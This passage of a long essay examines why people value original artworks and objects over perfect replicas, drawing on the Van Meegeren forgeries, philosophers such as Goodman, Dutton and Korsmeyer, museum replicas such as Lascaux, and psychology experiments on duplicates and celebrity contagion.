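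Van Meegeren also chose his subject well. Vermeer's accepted works included a biblical scene, *Christ in the House of Martha and Mary*, unlike the domestic interiors that made him famous. Keazor explains in *Mieux que l'original* (2013) that historians had long hoped for more such pictures and would be less sceptical when one turned up. Van Meegeren spent seven months in 1936 and 1937 painting *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus*. Abraham Bredius, a leading authority on Dutch painting, called it "the masterpiece of Johannes Vermeer of Delft", and the Boymans Museum in Rotterdam put it on show. A New Statesman review (2021) of Paul Coremans's technical study of the forgeries gives the price as the equivalent of £52,000.

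Forgery was too profitable for Van Meegeren to give up for the sake of humiliating the critics, so he kept quiet and went on to paint more than a dozen false Vermeers, Terborchs and de Hoochs, making about £600,000. According to Essential Vermeer, he once sold a head of Christ through an intermediary and then "found" the *Last Supper* for which it was supposedly a study. The same buyer eagerly bought that too.

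Hermann Göring bought one of the false Vermeers. After the war the Dutch authorities arrested Van Meegeren for selling a national treasure to the enemy, and he defended himself by confessing that he had painted it. Some critics refused to believe him, even years later. Coremans's laboratory work and later measurements of lead and radium in the paint supported the confession. The New Statesman reviewer calls science "the hero of the hour", although scientists became involved only after Göring's purchase had led to the arrest. Dutton thinks some of the forgeries might otherwise still pass as genuine.

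Van Meegeren invented the composition of *Emmaus*, so the forgery had no original Vermeer to match. It therefore tests whether a picture's origin affects its value at all, but not whether a duplicate is as good as its original. The paint and canvas were the same after he confessed, yet visitors' opinion of the picture collapsed. The art historian Bernard Berenson, quoted in The Art Newspaper (2006), said that once someone pronounces the word "forgery", "we actually see the object as less and less beautiful". Either *Emmaus* had never been as good as people thought, or some of its value had depended on Vermeer's having painted it, or its admirers were now being unfair.

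### A difference for historians

Alfred Lessing argued in *What Is Wrong with a Forgery?* (1965) that *Emmaus*, Van Meegeren's fake Vermeer, was as beautiful after the forger's confession as before. The confession mattered to historians, lawyers and dealers, he thought, but not to anyone judging the picture by eye. The painting lacked originality, because Van Meegeren was repeating in the twentieth century a way of painting that Vermeer had found in the seventeenth. Lessing considered this an art-historical failing, not an aesthetic one. The writer Arthur Koestler was harsher that year. As Dutton summarises him, a person who pays a fortune for a Picasso drawing but has no interest in a reproduction he couldn't tell from it is at best confused and at worst a snob.

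In *Individuals* (1959), P. F. Strawson suggested that we identify a painting with one particular canvas only because our methods of reproduction are poor. If we could copy paintings perfectly, he thought, the original would have the kind of interest that a poem's manuscript has. People pay a great deal for a poem in Keats's handwriting, but nobody thinks they must see the manuscript to judge the poem.

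Lessing and Strawson both give up the claim that a perfect forgery is worth less as art. A replica that no test will expose is not a problem for their position. If anything, their position is strongest in that case, because a sceptic can no longer say that the copy must be slightly worse somewhere.

The difficulty is that they have to leave out whether a picture was ground-breaking, which is surely part of what makes it good as art but isn't visible on its surface. Hopkins (2005), in *Aesthetics, Experience & Discrimination*, points out that two works could look exactly alike although only one was original for its time. Lessing can agree that this originality matters but refuse to call it aesthetic. Tomáš Kulka has long argued for such a division. In *Artistic Value and the Argument about Originality*, he holds that works of art have artistic as well as aesthetic value, and that artistic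 value is just as essential to judging them. On his view, two pictures can be equally beautiful although only one is an important work. The quarrel over forgery is then partly about the word "aesthetic", but we still need to know whether a perfect replica shares the artistic value of its original.

### Learning to see the difference

Nelson Goodman's *Languages of Art* (1968) contains the best-known argument that knowing about a forgery changes what we see. In his example, Rembrandt's *Lucretia* is on the left and a superb imitation is on the right. You know from documents and X-rays which is which, but you can't see any difference just by looking. Goodman argued that there could still be an aesthetic difference between them for you now, because knowing that they differ is evidence of a difference you might learn to see. That knowledge also makes your present looking a kind of training, so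 it changes how you look at them today. Similarly, a teacher who knows she has twins in her class starts to study their faces before she can tell them apart.

Van Meegeren's career supports Goodman on this point. Today an amateur can often tell a Van Meegeren from a Vermeer, which the best experts of the 1930s could not. Allesøe (2018) explains in *Goodman and Cavell on fakes* that the experts judged each new discovery by comparing it with the Vermeers they already accepted. Once they accepted *Emmaus*, it became one of the standards, which made the next forgery easier to accept. Dutton adds that the forged faces have heavy-lidded, sunken eyes found nowhere in Vermeer, and that the later forgeries are full of such features. He wonders how *Isaac Blessing Jacob* fooled anybody. After the forgeries were exposed, historians removed them from Vermeer's work and classed them separately, and their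 resemblance to one another became obvious.

People learn to appreciate art from examples, and an undetected forgery teaches them false connections between styles, qualities and periods. Irvin (2007), in *Forgery and the Corruption of Aesthetic Understanding*, regards this as a harm that earlier accounts of forgery had neglected. It is a good reason to object to Van Meegeren's fake Vermeers, but it hardly applies to replicas. Someone who studied a perfect copy of a real Vermeer, believing it to be the original, would learn nothing false about how Vermeer handled light. At worst, if both pictures were displayed as genuine, she might think he had painted the scene twice.

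Goodman argued only that an original and a forgery differ aesthetically, not that the original must be the better picture. He thought that if Rembrandt copied a painting by his teacher Pieter Lastman, the copy might well be better than the Lastman. So even if Goodman's argument succeeds, the claim that a forgery is worth less needs further support.

### When there is nothing left to learn

The assumption that nobody will ever tell the pictures apart weakens Goodman's argument more than any other. If you know that there is no difference to find, you no longer have evidence of one, and looking can't train you to detect it. You still look at the pictures differently because you know which is which, but thoughts can alter experience without revealing anything. In Hopkins's example, a comedian persuades us that we can hear absurd English sentences in an Italian aria. We do hear them, but we learn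 nothing about the aria. Goodman had reason to take the viewer's altered experience more seriously because it was a step towards telling the pictures apart, which the new assumption rules out.

Goodman saw this problem. If somebody proved that no one would ever see a difference between the pictures, he argued, then whether they differed aesthetically would depend on that proof, which nobody can obtain merely by looking. He concluded that the case does not support the view that looking decides everything.

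Hopkins shows that this doesn't answer a more careful opponent, who holds that two pictures differ aesthetically for you only if you could *come* to tell them apart. Goodman has refuted the stricter view that you must be able to tell them apart today. The more careful opponent can accept everything Goodman says about training and twins, and still conclude that perfect doubles never differ aesthetically. She doesn't think looking alone can establish whether two pictures are perfect doubles, so it doesn't bother her that a proof would have to come from elsewhere. Her view is the one Goodman's own argument supports.

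Goodman's view also has an odd consequence in less extreme cases. Each year that experts fail to find a difference makes it less likely that one exists. The aesthetic difference between the *Lucretia* and its imitation should therefore shrink with each failure, although the facts about who painted them stay the same. Goodman could reply that nobody will ever know that experts have stopped improving. That is a fair reply for any real painting, and MSCHF's Kevin Wiesner conceded something similar about his Warhols. But it doesn't work for a replica that by definition matches the original in every present property.

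Hopkins tries to save the conclusion by replacing the part about training. He borrows an example from Kendall Walton, who imagined a society that makes no paintings but makes *guernicas*, reliefs with the colours and shapes of Picasso's *Guernica* whose surfaces stick out from the wall in various ways. Picasso's picture looks violent and disturbing to us, but people who grew up with guernicas would notice its flatness, and it might look cold or even restful to them. How a picture looks depends on what we compare it with, so two indistinguishable pictures can look different to someone who compares them with different things.

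Hopkins holds that one way of seeing a picture is right simply because it matches how the picture is. If you see the left-hand picture as a Rembrandt and the right-hand one as an imitation, and that is what they are, the difference in your experience reflects a real difference between them, without any future test. If someone swaps the pictures overnight, you will have the same experiences the next morning, but both will be wrong.

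Hopkins grants that the replica can support every experience that the original can. But he argues that only the experience of the original would be true, and that this can be a reason to want it. He compares the issue to Robert Nozick's *experience machine*, a device that would give you a wonderful life consisting entirely of illusions. If you would refuse to plug in, you already care whether your experiences are true. Hopkins admits he has not shown that people can *see* a picture as a Vermeer, as opposed to looking at it and believing that Vermeer painted it. He claims only that his critics have given no reason to doubt that people can.

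### Art as achievement

Dutton rejects the claim that only what we can perceive counts. He imagines that Smith hears a dazzling new recording of Liszt's *Transcendental Études*, then learns from his friend Jones that the pianist played at practice speed and engineers sped up the tape. Smith loses his enthusiasm, although the sound is the same and he couldn't have detected the trick by ear. Koestler's view implies that Smith is a snob. Dutton thinks Smith is right, because Smith had admired a feat of playing that nobody had performed.

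Dutton generalises this to all the arts. A painting is the result of something a person did, and understanding it involves knowing what problem the painter faced. Fifteenth-century Italian painters, for instance, had to give the Virgin a red robe and a blue cloak, which are hard to harmonise. Ghirlandaio shrank the cloak and toned it down with grey, while Filippino Lippi covered the robe with it completely. Anyone can enjoy the colours, but a viewer who doesn't know the rule won't see that the painter solved a problem. Likewise, if a carving we admire turns out to be a stone shaped by the weather, we can still call it graceful but not witty.

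Dutton's account explains what was wrong with *Emmaus* without denying that it was well made. Van Meegeren's achievement was to imitate seventeenth-century painting effectively in the twentieth, which Dutton calls "far from negligible". He says that if some of the canvases had come from the seventeenth century, they might have deserved a place in a museum, if only as examples of an antique genre. Dutton also notes that the pictures are original Van Meegerens, for what that is worth, but people had been praising them for a different achievement.

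Dutton objects to forgery because it misrepresents what somebody achieved, and a wrong name is neither necessary nor sufficient for that. A pianist who announces an improvisation and then plays a piece he composed in advance misleads his audience, although every note is his own. If some decent stanzas by Keats turned out to be Shelley's, critics would hardly need to reassess them. Allesøe imagines discovering that an equally gifted assistant of Leonardo's painted the *Mona Lisa*, and he doubts that its smile would seem any less mysterious. Dutton could largely agree, since a painter of the same period with the same gifts would have solved the same problems.

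Dutton's view holds even if no future test could expose a forgery, because what the painter did is a fact about the past. People who admire a forgery as the original are mistaken even if no one can ever find out. However, his view supports the preference for originals less than it seems to, because it shows that it matters who made a picture, but not that it matters which canvas we look at. He objects to false labels, and a replica can be labelled honestly. A music lover can admire a pianist's achievement on an honest recording, and it would be strange to tell her that only the people in the hall had heard it. In the same way, someone who looks at a perfect replica of a Vermeer, knowing what it is, can see how Vermeer placed the window and balanced the blue against the yellow.

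### Whether paintings could be like novels

A paperback of *Emma* is as good a copy of the novel as Jane Austen's manuscript would be, and a careful performance of a Haydn symphony is genuine even if the orchestra plays from photocopies. Goodman called such arts *allographic*. He called painting *autographic*, because even the most exact copy of a painting doesn't count as genuine. He argued that a text has an alphabet and a symphony has a score, so we can check a copy by its spelling or its notes. Painting has neither, and any slight difference in colour or texture may matter, so the only way to establish that a canvas is the *Lucretia* is to establish that Rembrandt painted it.

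You can't forge a copy of a Haydn symphony, because any correct copy is a genuine copy. You can forge the manuscript in Haydn's hand, or write new music and put an old composer's name on it. The violinist Fritz Kreisler did the latter for years, attributing his own pieces to Vivaldi and other composers until he admitted in 1935 that he had written them. This was much like Van Meegeren painting new pictures and passing them off as Vermeers.

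Gregory Currie thinks that painting is in principle no different from the other arts. Bertamini and Blakemore (2019), in *Seeing a Work of Art Indirectly*, quote his 1985 thesis that a picture and a copy differ in an aesthetically relevant way if and only if there is actually a perceptible difference between them. A perfect replica would then have all of the original's aesthetic value. In *Works as physical objects*, Currie predicts that if people often made such copies, the "aura of indispensability" around originals would fade. Collectors might still pay high prices for originals out of personal or historical interest, as they do for manuscripts.

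This doesn't commit Currie to Lessing's view that only looks matter. Windsor, in *There is no aesthetic experience of the genuine*, lists him with Dutton among the philosophers who think a work's aesthetic qualities depend partly on how its maker produced it. The two ideas are compatible because a copy can convey the original maker's achievement, as when readers of a paperback admire what Austen did.

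*Artworks are Not Valuable for Their Own Sake* defends a similar conclusion with an imaginary club called the Cinemaniacs, whose members insist on watching the original print of a film, the one the editor physically put together. They admit that a good copy gives exactly the same experience, but they think the original has far more artistic value. Most of us find this silly, but a Cinemaniac can ask why it is any sillier than insisting on the original canvas. If a painting has final value as art, over and above the experience it gives, then it is hard to explain why an original film print doesn't. The paper concludes that neither does, because works of art are valuable as art for the experiences of understanding they provide, and a perfect copy provides those equally well.

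The original would still have what the paper calls *artifact value*, which comes from a connection with important people, places or events. If the print of *The Passion of Joan of Arc* that Carl Dreyer and his editor assembled still existed, an archive would be right to spend more on it than on any copy. Picasso's *Les Demoiselles d'Avignon* also has artifact value, but this value isn't limited to art, since his shaving kit might have it too. On this view, a copy of the *Demoiselles* would also put the viewer in touch with Picasso's originality, because it matches the painting by design and not by chance. The objection that the copy would be derivative, while the painting was revolutionary, therefore fails.

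Someone who loves paintings can answer the Cinemaniac by pointing out that Dreyer made his film to be copied and distributed, while Vermeer did not make his paintings for that purpose. A painting also bears the marks of the painter's hand. Jerrold Levinson suggests that we imagine the artist's gesture more vividly when we know that it produced the surface in front of us. The paper's reply is that a perfect copy should help the imagination just as much, particularly if the viewer believes it is the original. That is probably true of vividness, but the gestures a viewer imagines in front of the replica never happened on that surface, and this will matter to someone who agrees with Hopkins about true experience.

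Unlike Goodman's view, the paper's view depends on copies that nobody could ever tell from the original. The paper accepts that no one can make such copies of paintings, so it recommends no change in what museums do. Its argument also does not count against Van Meegeren's critics, because even a very good forgery in Vermeer's style would not give the same experience as any actual Vermeer.

### The queue for the Gettysburg Address

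In 2009 the Library of Congress displayed Abraham Lincoln's original draft of the Gettysburg Address for the bicentennial of his birth, and people queued to see it. When the library displayed a facsimile that the naked eye could not distinguish from the draft, nobody queued. Carolyn Korsmeyer uses this case in *Things: In Touch with the Past* (2019). People didn't come for the beauty of Lincoln's handwriting, so Dutton's account of artistic achievement doesn't explain the queue. Korsmeyer explains it by arguing that being genuine is itself an aesthetic property, which people experience as a thrill or "a small dose of awe".

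She thinks visitors feel that an object is genuine, rather than seeing it as they see the colour of the ink. Matthes reports her account in *Authenticity and the Aesthetic Experience of History*: believing an object to be genuine has a feeling of its own, which affects the experience of looking at it. The feeling comes from a sense of contact across time, so people can have it about humble things. Harriet Smith in Austen's *Emma* secretly keeps the stub of a pencil that Mr Elton has thrown away. After a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, people went out to look for fragments because they wanted to hold something from outer space.

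The queue is weaker evidence than it appears. Visitors knew that the facsimile was a facsimile. If the library had secretly put it in the case on the day of the anniversary, people would presumably have queued for it and felt the same thrill, because the thrill depends on believing that the sheet is genuine, and they would have believed that whichever sheet was there. Korsmeyer can accept this, since she says that the magic goes when people discover a deception. Her view also holds when no test on the object can identify the original, as long as a catalogue or a witness can still justify the belief. It is harder to defend if the records are lost too. One of MSCHF's 1,000 buyers owns the genuine sheet, but none of them has good reason to believe it is theirs and feel the thrill.

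Currie has doubted that contact is what people care about. A review of Korsmeyer's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses Currie's comparison between a picture that Picasso painted but barely touched and another that he handled much more. The first would obviously be worth more, but the reviewer replies that this might simply be because it is a better painting. A fairer test would compare it with an identical-looking copy that somebody else painted and Picasso later handled just as much. If touch is what counts, both should gain equally from it. Most people would probably still want the one Picasso painted. If so, his making the picture must count for something that touch doesn't provide.

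Windsor's objection is more basic. He is willing to suppose that the visitors' experience is aesthetic, but he denies that it is an experience of *genuineness*, because he thinks there is no such property. Like Thomas, he points out that a thing is genuine only in some respect. The facsimile isn't the genuine Address, but it is a genuine facsimile, and rubbish can be genuine too. Calling an object genuine means only that somebody has identified it correctly, and that isn't what moves visitors to the Library of Congress.

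According to Windsor, she is moved because Lincoln wrote on this sheet. The Chelyabinsk collectors were moved because their stones came from space, and Harriet because the pencil was Mr Elton's. These facts share nothing that deserves to be called "genuineness", and adding the word can even spoil the effect, since if a guide tells you that Lincoln *genuinely* wrote the draft, you may start to doubt it. Windsor suspects that the sense of being in touch with the past comes from imagination, and that it feels different in each case because people are imagining different things.

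Windsor's argument leaves the preference for originals intact and gives a better account of what it is for, since visitors still want the sheet that Lincoln wrote on, and no facsimile is that sheet. Korsmeyer can no longer appeal to one general property to explain all the cases. She can still say that knowing an object's history can affect how it strikes us, and Hopkins needs that observation too.

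### Replicas in museums

Matthes makes a different objection to Korsmeyer. Contact alone can't explain why people queue, because one of Lincoln's socks would put visitors in touch with him just as well. Similarly, crowds gather at the *Mona Lisa* but not at Leonardo's lesser-known drawings. What people know about an object's place in history explains much of the attraction, and Matthes argues that a replica can sometimes support that knowledge as well as an original.

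At the Montshire Museum of Science in Vermont, visitors can press buttons to hear how the local birds would have sounded at different points in the state's history. The museum constructed these soundscapes from evidence about which species lived there, since nobody was recording birds in Vermont in 1875. Matthes thinks that someone listening with her eyes closed is still having an aesthetic experience of history. He also cites Arthur Danto's description of how moving it is to stand among the guns on the Gettysburg battlefield, many of which are replicas. He retells the anthropologist Shannon Lee Dawdy's conversation with Tom, a clock dealer in New Orleans who loves patina, the surface that things acquire with age. If a clock is too dirty, Tom cleans it and fakes a new patina.

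These cases show that people can get something valuable from a replica, but none shows that it is the same thing they get from an original. The guns at Gettysburg stand on the battlefield, and a visitor might be less moved by the same guns in a car park in Ohio. Tom puts his false patina on clocks that really are old. The birdsong is the best example, because no part of the exhibit comes from 1875. But a listener who wants to know what a Vermont morning was like has no particular morning in mind, so there is no original for her to miss.

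The painted cave at Lascaux, in south-western France, offers a clearer comparison. It opened to the public in 1948 and closed in 1963 because carbon dioxide, heat and humidity were damaging the pictures. Bertamini and Blakemore describe its three successors. Lascaux II, which opened in 1983 a few hundred metres away, reproduces two of the main chambers. The painter Monique Peytral projected photographs onto the walls and painted over them with the original artists' methods and materials. Lascaux II is the most visited Palaeolithic site in the world. Lascaux III is a travelling exhibition. Lascaux IV, which dates from 2016, recreates the cave's temperature, air pressure and damp smell, and plays the sound of the teenager who discovered the cave in 1940 whistling for his dog.

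Visitors to Lascaux II can't see the original cave, so their numbers don't show that people are indifferent to it. Bertamini and Blakemore noticed that some of their friends were delighted by Lascaux II while others saw no point in travelling to a copy. In their survey of 246 people, about half would not consider seeing even a perfect reproduction in place of a famous painting, though about one in seven would have paid the full ticket price to see one.

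The replicas can also offer things the original doesn't. No one can hear the boy whistling in the real cave. In a piece for OUPblog, Matthes mentions replicas of Greek and Roman statues in their original bright colours, which the surviving marble has lost. A painted replica may be closer to what the sculptor wanted people to see. Anyone who agrees with Lessing that a statue's value as art lies in its appearance should perhaps prefer the replica to the battered original.

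Matthes hopes that a better opinion of replicas will help museums return stolen objects, by keeping copies for their visitors and sending the originals back. That hope is reasonable, but it depends on the original being worth more than a copy to the people claiming it. If a perfect replica were as good in every way, the museum could settle the claim by sending them the copy.

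## Experiments on originals and duplicates

To study how people react to a perfect replica, psychologists have to ask them to imagine one or trick them into thinking one is in front of them. Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom tricked young children by showing each child a scientific-looking machine and saying it could copy any object. The machine was a conjurer's cabinet, and an accomplice behind a screen slipped in a matching item.

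### Sleep toys, a goblet and a hamster

In an experiment with children aged three to six, some had a toy that they took to bed every night. According to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*, a quarter of these children refused to let the experimenters copy it, and most of the others wanted the original back afterwards. In *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008), Hood and Bloom report that children were more willing to accept an identical replacement for a toy they merely liked.

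So the children weren't refusing every copy. But a child who can't sleep without her rabbit has more to lose if the copy is faulty, and that might explain some of the refusals. Hood and Bloom's other study avoided this problem by using an object the children had never seen. They put a metal goblet in the machine and told six-year-olds either that it was made of precious metal or that it had once belonged to the Queen. The children thought a copy of the silver goblet was worth as much as the original, but they often valued the Queen's goblet above its copy. They seem to have understood that the machine could copy the silver but not the goblet's history.

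Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom (2012), in *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, used the same trick with a live hamster. Children of five and six thought the second hamster had more of the first one's physical features than of its memories. To check whether the children doubted that a machine could copy any record of past events, the experimenters compared the hamster with a digital camera. The children thought the events stored in the camera were more likely to be copied than the hamster's memories. When the experimenters named the first hamster, the children thought the second had even fewer of the first one's memories.

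A child could fairly say that the second hamster can't remember things that never happened to it, even though an exact copy of the first hamster's brain would presumably store whatever the original stored. The study also tests what children think copying preserves, so it doesn't show which hamster they would prefer.

### Which one is yours

To prefer one of two identical things, you have to keep track of which is which. Gelman, Noles and Stilwell (2014), in *Tracking the Actions and Possessions of Agents*, tested this ability in 48 three-year-olds and 56 adults, using sets of three unfamiliar objects. In half of the sets, the objects looked exactly alike. The experimenter put one object down and said "This is yours", or gave it a made-up name such as "sarn", then moved all three to new positions on a tray while the participant watched. The participant then had to point to that object.

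Children who had heard that the object was theirs averaged 4.5 right answers out of six, while those who had heard only its name averaged 2.8. Guessing would give two. Adults got almost everything right in both conditions. In earlier experiments by Gelman and others, three-year-olds kept track of their own object even when it was a piece of styrofoam, and they preferred their own objects to the rest.

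Nobody famous had touched the styrofoam, and it was neither rare nor valuable. The children seem to have liked it because it was theirs. This helps explain why a child wants her own rabbit back, but most people who want a museum to show the real Vermeer don't expect to own it.

### What the artist did

In *Art and authenticity* (2012), George Newman and Bloom tested two explanations for why people value an original work of art above an identical duplicate. Their five experiments all used imaginary cases. One explanation is that people value the creative performance behind the work, as Dutton does. The other is *contagion*, the idea that something of the artist passes into the work through touch.

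*The psychology behind the appeal of original artwork* (Jarrett, 2012) describes an experiment in which 180 people estimated the value of two paintings of the same covered bridge. Half read that two artists had painted the same scene by coincidence, and half read that one artist had seen the other's painting and copied it. Everyone read that only one of each painting existed. The first group gave the paintings similar values, while the second valued the copy especially low and the original especially high.

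Rarity can't explain this, because the pictures were equally rare in both stories. The low value of the copy fits the performance account, since the copyist hadn't come up with the picture himself. The high value of the first version fits less well, because its painter had done the same thing in both stories, but people valued the picture more when somebody had copied it. They may have taken the copying as a sign of quality.

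In the last of the five experiments, 256 people read about a sculptor making a bronze or a craftsman making furniture. They valued the bronze much more highly when the sculptor worked on it with his hands than when he left the work to machinery, but the difference was far smaller for the furniture. The effect for the bronze was stronger when the sculptor made only one copy, so rarity did matter here. The preference for handwork could reflect contagion, but a sculptor who leaves the work to machinery has also done less sculpting. A cleaner test would keep the making the same and vary only how much the sculptor handled the finished bronze.

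Newman, Daniel Bartels and Rosanna Smith later studied whether people think a duplicate can *be* the original. In the first experiment, as Yale Daily News describes it, 37 people read about a man who cast an object in plastic, noticed that it was deteriorating, and recast it from the same mould. Some read that the object was a tool and others that it was a work of art. People tended to accept the recast tool as the same tool but not the recast sculpture as the same sculpture, a result also covered in The New York Times' *Giving Meaning to ‘Art’*. Chicago Booth's *Why We’ll Invest in a Banksy* summarizes the research as showing that people see art less like other objects and more like people.

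Hyperallergic's *Why Artworks Are Like People* quotes participants' reasons for denying that a duplicate of a painting called *Dawn* was *Dawn*. One wrote that it "wasn't touched by Frederick's hands", and another that "it has no soul". The first reason is a fact about the duplicate's history. The second sounds like a belief that artists put something into their pictures.

### Who wore the sweater

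Celebrity possessions are better for testing contagion, because a film star who wears a sweater usually didn't make it. In *Celebrity contagion and the value of objects* (2011), Newman, Gil Diesendruck and Bloom compared three explanations for why people buy such things. The sweater might remind its owner of the star, fetch a good price later, or seem to contain some remnant of the star.

In the first experiment of *Revisiting celebrity contagion and the value of objects*, by Chan, Jin and colleagues, 245 people each named a living person who was either a celebrity or someone they knew, and who was very moral, very immoral or a mixture of the two. They then rated a sweater, a watch and a pair of gloves belonging to that person. The person's morality accounted for about 22 per cent of the variation in how much participants valued the objects, and fame for about 5 per cent. Participants also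 wanted to shake hands with moral people and hold their things, whether or not those people were famous. Fame mattered far more to their guesses about what others would pay.

Admiration could cause both the wish for contact and the wish to own the sweater, so the researchers varied the contact in a second experiment with 455 people. Participants named a celebrity they admired or despised and rated how willing they would be to buy that person's sweater compared with an identical used one. Some then read either that it had been one of the celebrity's favourite sweaters or that the celebrity had never opened the box. More contact made people keener to buy an admired person's sweater and less keen to buy a despised person's. Other participants read that demand for the celebrity's things was high or low, and high demand made people keener to buy whether they admired or despised the celebrity.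 ScienceBlog instead describes the changes as sterilising the sweater and preventing its resale, but reports the same overall pattern.

A sweater that has never left its box can still remind you of the star, so association doesn't easily explain why contact mattered. Similarly, Hood suspects in Boston Review that most people would find it more offensive to hold a cookbook Hitler had used than a biography detailing his crimes, although the biography brings the crimes to mind more vividly. But Chan and colleagues point to work suggesting that the association and contact explanations overlap, because imagining the contact strengthens the association.

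In *Physical contact influences how much people pay at celebrity auctions*, Newman and Bloom used bids from three estate auctions to study what people pay with their own money. Items that people thought the owner had had more contact with sold for more if the owner was well liked, such as John F. Kennedy, and for less if the owner was disliked, such as the fraudster Bernard Madoff. Smithsonian Magazine reports that contact made no difference to the price of items that sold for more than $10,000, which were mostly jewellery. Perhaps people who spend that much think more about resale.

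In a follow-up experiment with 435 volunteers, people said they would pay substantially less for an admired celebrity's sweater if somebody sterilised it first, but more for a despised celebrity's. In *Transforming Celebrity Objects* (2017), Marchak and Hall found that when an owner replaced parts of a celebrity's possession, the extra value survived only in objects made of parts the celebrity had touched. Their participants treated the celebrity's influence as a residue that stays on those parts, not as a germ that spreads to new ones.

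Chan and colleagues knew of no published direct replication of the 2011 study, so they planned one with 1,200 people. They left out the third experiment because it relied on a technique with a poor replication record. In May 2025, a journal-independent reviewing service accepted the plan before they had collected any data (Chambers, 2025, *Does a "contagion effect" explain high valuation of celebrity items?*). One reviewer had advised against the project on the odd grounds that celebrity contagion wasn't an established enough theory to deserve replication.

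### Kennedy's sweater and a piece of the moon

People also value authentic objects that no admired person made or wore. In 2009 Brandy Frazier and colleagues reported that students in Britain and the United States rated many kinds of authentic objects above ordinary counterparts, with little difference between the countries. But an ordinary counterpart may differ from the authentic one in ways besides origin, so a stricter test needs an exact duplicate.

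In *Individualism and the Extended-Self*, Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues (2014) asked 241 adults in the United States and India to imagine that physicists had built a machine that could make exact copies of anything. Each person read about either a painting by a famous artist, a sweater that had belonged to Kennedy, a dinosaur bone or a moon rock. They rated the original and the duplicate on monetary value, how much they would like to own it, and whether it belonged in a museum. The researchers averaged the three ratings into a score out of 100.

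| Object | US: original | US: duplicate | India: original | India: duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | 75.8 | 38.5 | 69.9 | 57.0 |
| Kennedy's sweater | 78.5 | 28.6 | 59.9 | 49.1 |
| Dinosaur bone | 83.6 | 43.9 | 73.0 | 45.0 |
| Moon rock | 79.8 | 49.0 | 76.0 | 44.0 |

Americans scored the original sweater 50 points above its duplicate, while the gap in India was 11 points and not statistically significant. The gap for the painting was also much smaller in India. For the moon rock, it was about 31 points in both countries. The gap for the dinosaur bone was 40 points in the United States and 28 in India, but with only about 30 people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

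Because the Indian respondents might simply not have cared about Kennedy, Gjersoe and colleagues repeated the experiment with 609 new people and a sweater that had belonged to each person's favourite living celebrity. The Indian respondents now valued the original sweater more than the duplicate, but the gap was still larger among Americans. Responses to the bone and the rock again did not differ between the countries. The experiment measured only monetary value, so some people may have been guessing the market price instead of saying what they cared about.

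Gjersoe and colleagues think that Americans value objects tied to particular people more than Indians do because American culture puts more weight on the individual. They also considered whether Indians might be less inclined to believe in contagion, but the research they cite suggests the opposite. In one study of transplants, Indian adults worried about receiving even a skin graft or a pacemaker from a bad person, while Americans worried only about internal organs such as the heart. If a belief in contagion were enough to make people want the original sweater, the Indian respondents should have wanted it at least as much as the Americans did. However, people who fear catching something from a bad person may not be equally hopeful about catching something from a good one.

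Most of the explanations don't easily fit the bone and the rock, since no artist made them and no celebrity wore them. Association with the moon doesn't help much either, because an exact copy could remind you of the moon just as well. Rarity and price are more promising, since a moon rock is rare and the researchers told people the original's market value. But silver is also rare and valuable, and six-year-olds were happy with a machine-made copy of a silver goblet. The simplest explanation is that people wanted a rock that came from the moon, which the copy didn't.

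### Originals in the gallery

If people value originals, looking at one might feel different from looking at a copy. In *The Physiological Impact of Viewing Original Artworks vs. Reprints*, Worrell, Kirkpatrick and colleagues took physiological measurements from 50 staff and students at King's College London. Half of them looked at five paintings in the Courtauld Gallery, including Manet's *A Bar at the Folies-Bergère* and Van Gogh's self-portrait with a bandaged ear. The others looked at good reproductions in a room with similar temperature, humidity and lighting. Both groups spent three minutes on each picture.

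Cortisol, a stress hormone, fell by 22 per cent in the gallery group and did not fall significantly in the other group. Two markers of inflammation also fell among the gallery visitors. King's College London's announcement, *The positive impact of art on the body* (2025), credits these effects to viewing art in galleries. That is safer than crediting the originals, because the gallery group not only saw real Manets but also spent twenty minutes in a gallery. Also, a significant fall in one group but not the other doesn't by itself show a significant difference between the groups.

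Worrell and colleagues also describe a 2018 experiment by Siri and others, who showed original paintings and digital images of the same size in the same gallery. Viewers found the originals more emotionally evocative, but their heart rate and skin conductance did not differ significantly. In an unpublished brain-imaging study publicised by the Mauritshuis in The Hague, the response to real paintings was about ten times as strong as the response to posters. The difference was clearest in the precuneus, a region involved in thinking about oneself and one's past. But a poster differs from a painting in surface and colour as well as in origin, so it is a poor substitute for a perfect replica.

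Studies of self-reported experience mostly find small differences between originals and reproductions. In *Is there any (emotional) difference between seeing art in the museum*, Miller, Alvarez and colleagues (2026) showed new participants eight works on laboratory computers that museum visitors had already rated. The museum ratings were only marginally higher. People at the computers more often reported a disengaged experience, but less often a negative one. Miller and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found little evidence that seeing an original rather than a reproduction has any systematic effect. Another recent study, *Emotional responses to art in situ and on screen*, deliberately showed originals in the museum and reproductions on screen, because that is how people usually see them. This makes sense for a museum, but it can't separate the effect of an object's origin from the effect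 of the building.

Ratings of originals and reproductions may differ little because viewers allow for what a reproduction lacks. On the *facsimile accommodation* hypothesis, which Miller and colleagues discuss, viewers know that they are looking at a reproduction and rate the picture as they imagine the original to be. This could also explain why people can enjoy a reproduction nearly as much as a painting while thinking it worth far less. If so, people's main reason for preferring originals isn't that the experience is better.

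### Whether the preference rests on a mistake

A sceptic could use these experiments to argue against the preference itself:

1. People prefer originals because they believe that an essence has passed into them.
2. No essence passes into anything.
3. So the preference for originals rests on a mistake.

Hood defends something like the first premise, holding that people intuitively believe in a hidden property that makes each thing what it is. The University of Bristol quotes him as saying that even if a machine copied a favourite object down to the atomic level, we would still prefer the original because "it has an essence."

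The best evidence for this premise is the sterilised sweater. Cleaning a sweater doesn't change who wore it, so someone who cared only about its history should pay the same for it afterwards, but people said they would pay much less. However, Americans also gave a low score to the exact duplicate of Kennedy's sweater, which would contain a perfect copy of any sweat in the wool but lack the original's history. A belief in an essence that washes out and that machines can't copy would explain both results. So would a wish to own something that really came off the celebrity's body, such as sweat or a lock of hair, and that wish doesn't require any false belief.

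Several of the findings don't depend on touch. Nobody had to touch the moon rock to make it worth more than its duplicate. In the covered-bridge experiment, both artists presumably handled their own canvases, yet people still valued one picture less when they thought it was a copy. Some researchers have responded by widening the idea of contagion. Chan and colleagues describe work on the Beatles' *White Album*, which had about three million original pressings. Copies with low serial numbers sell for more, which the researchers explain by saying that contagion also depends on how close in time an object is to its source.

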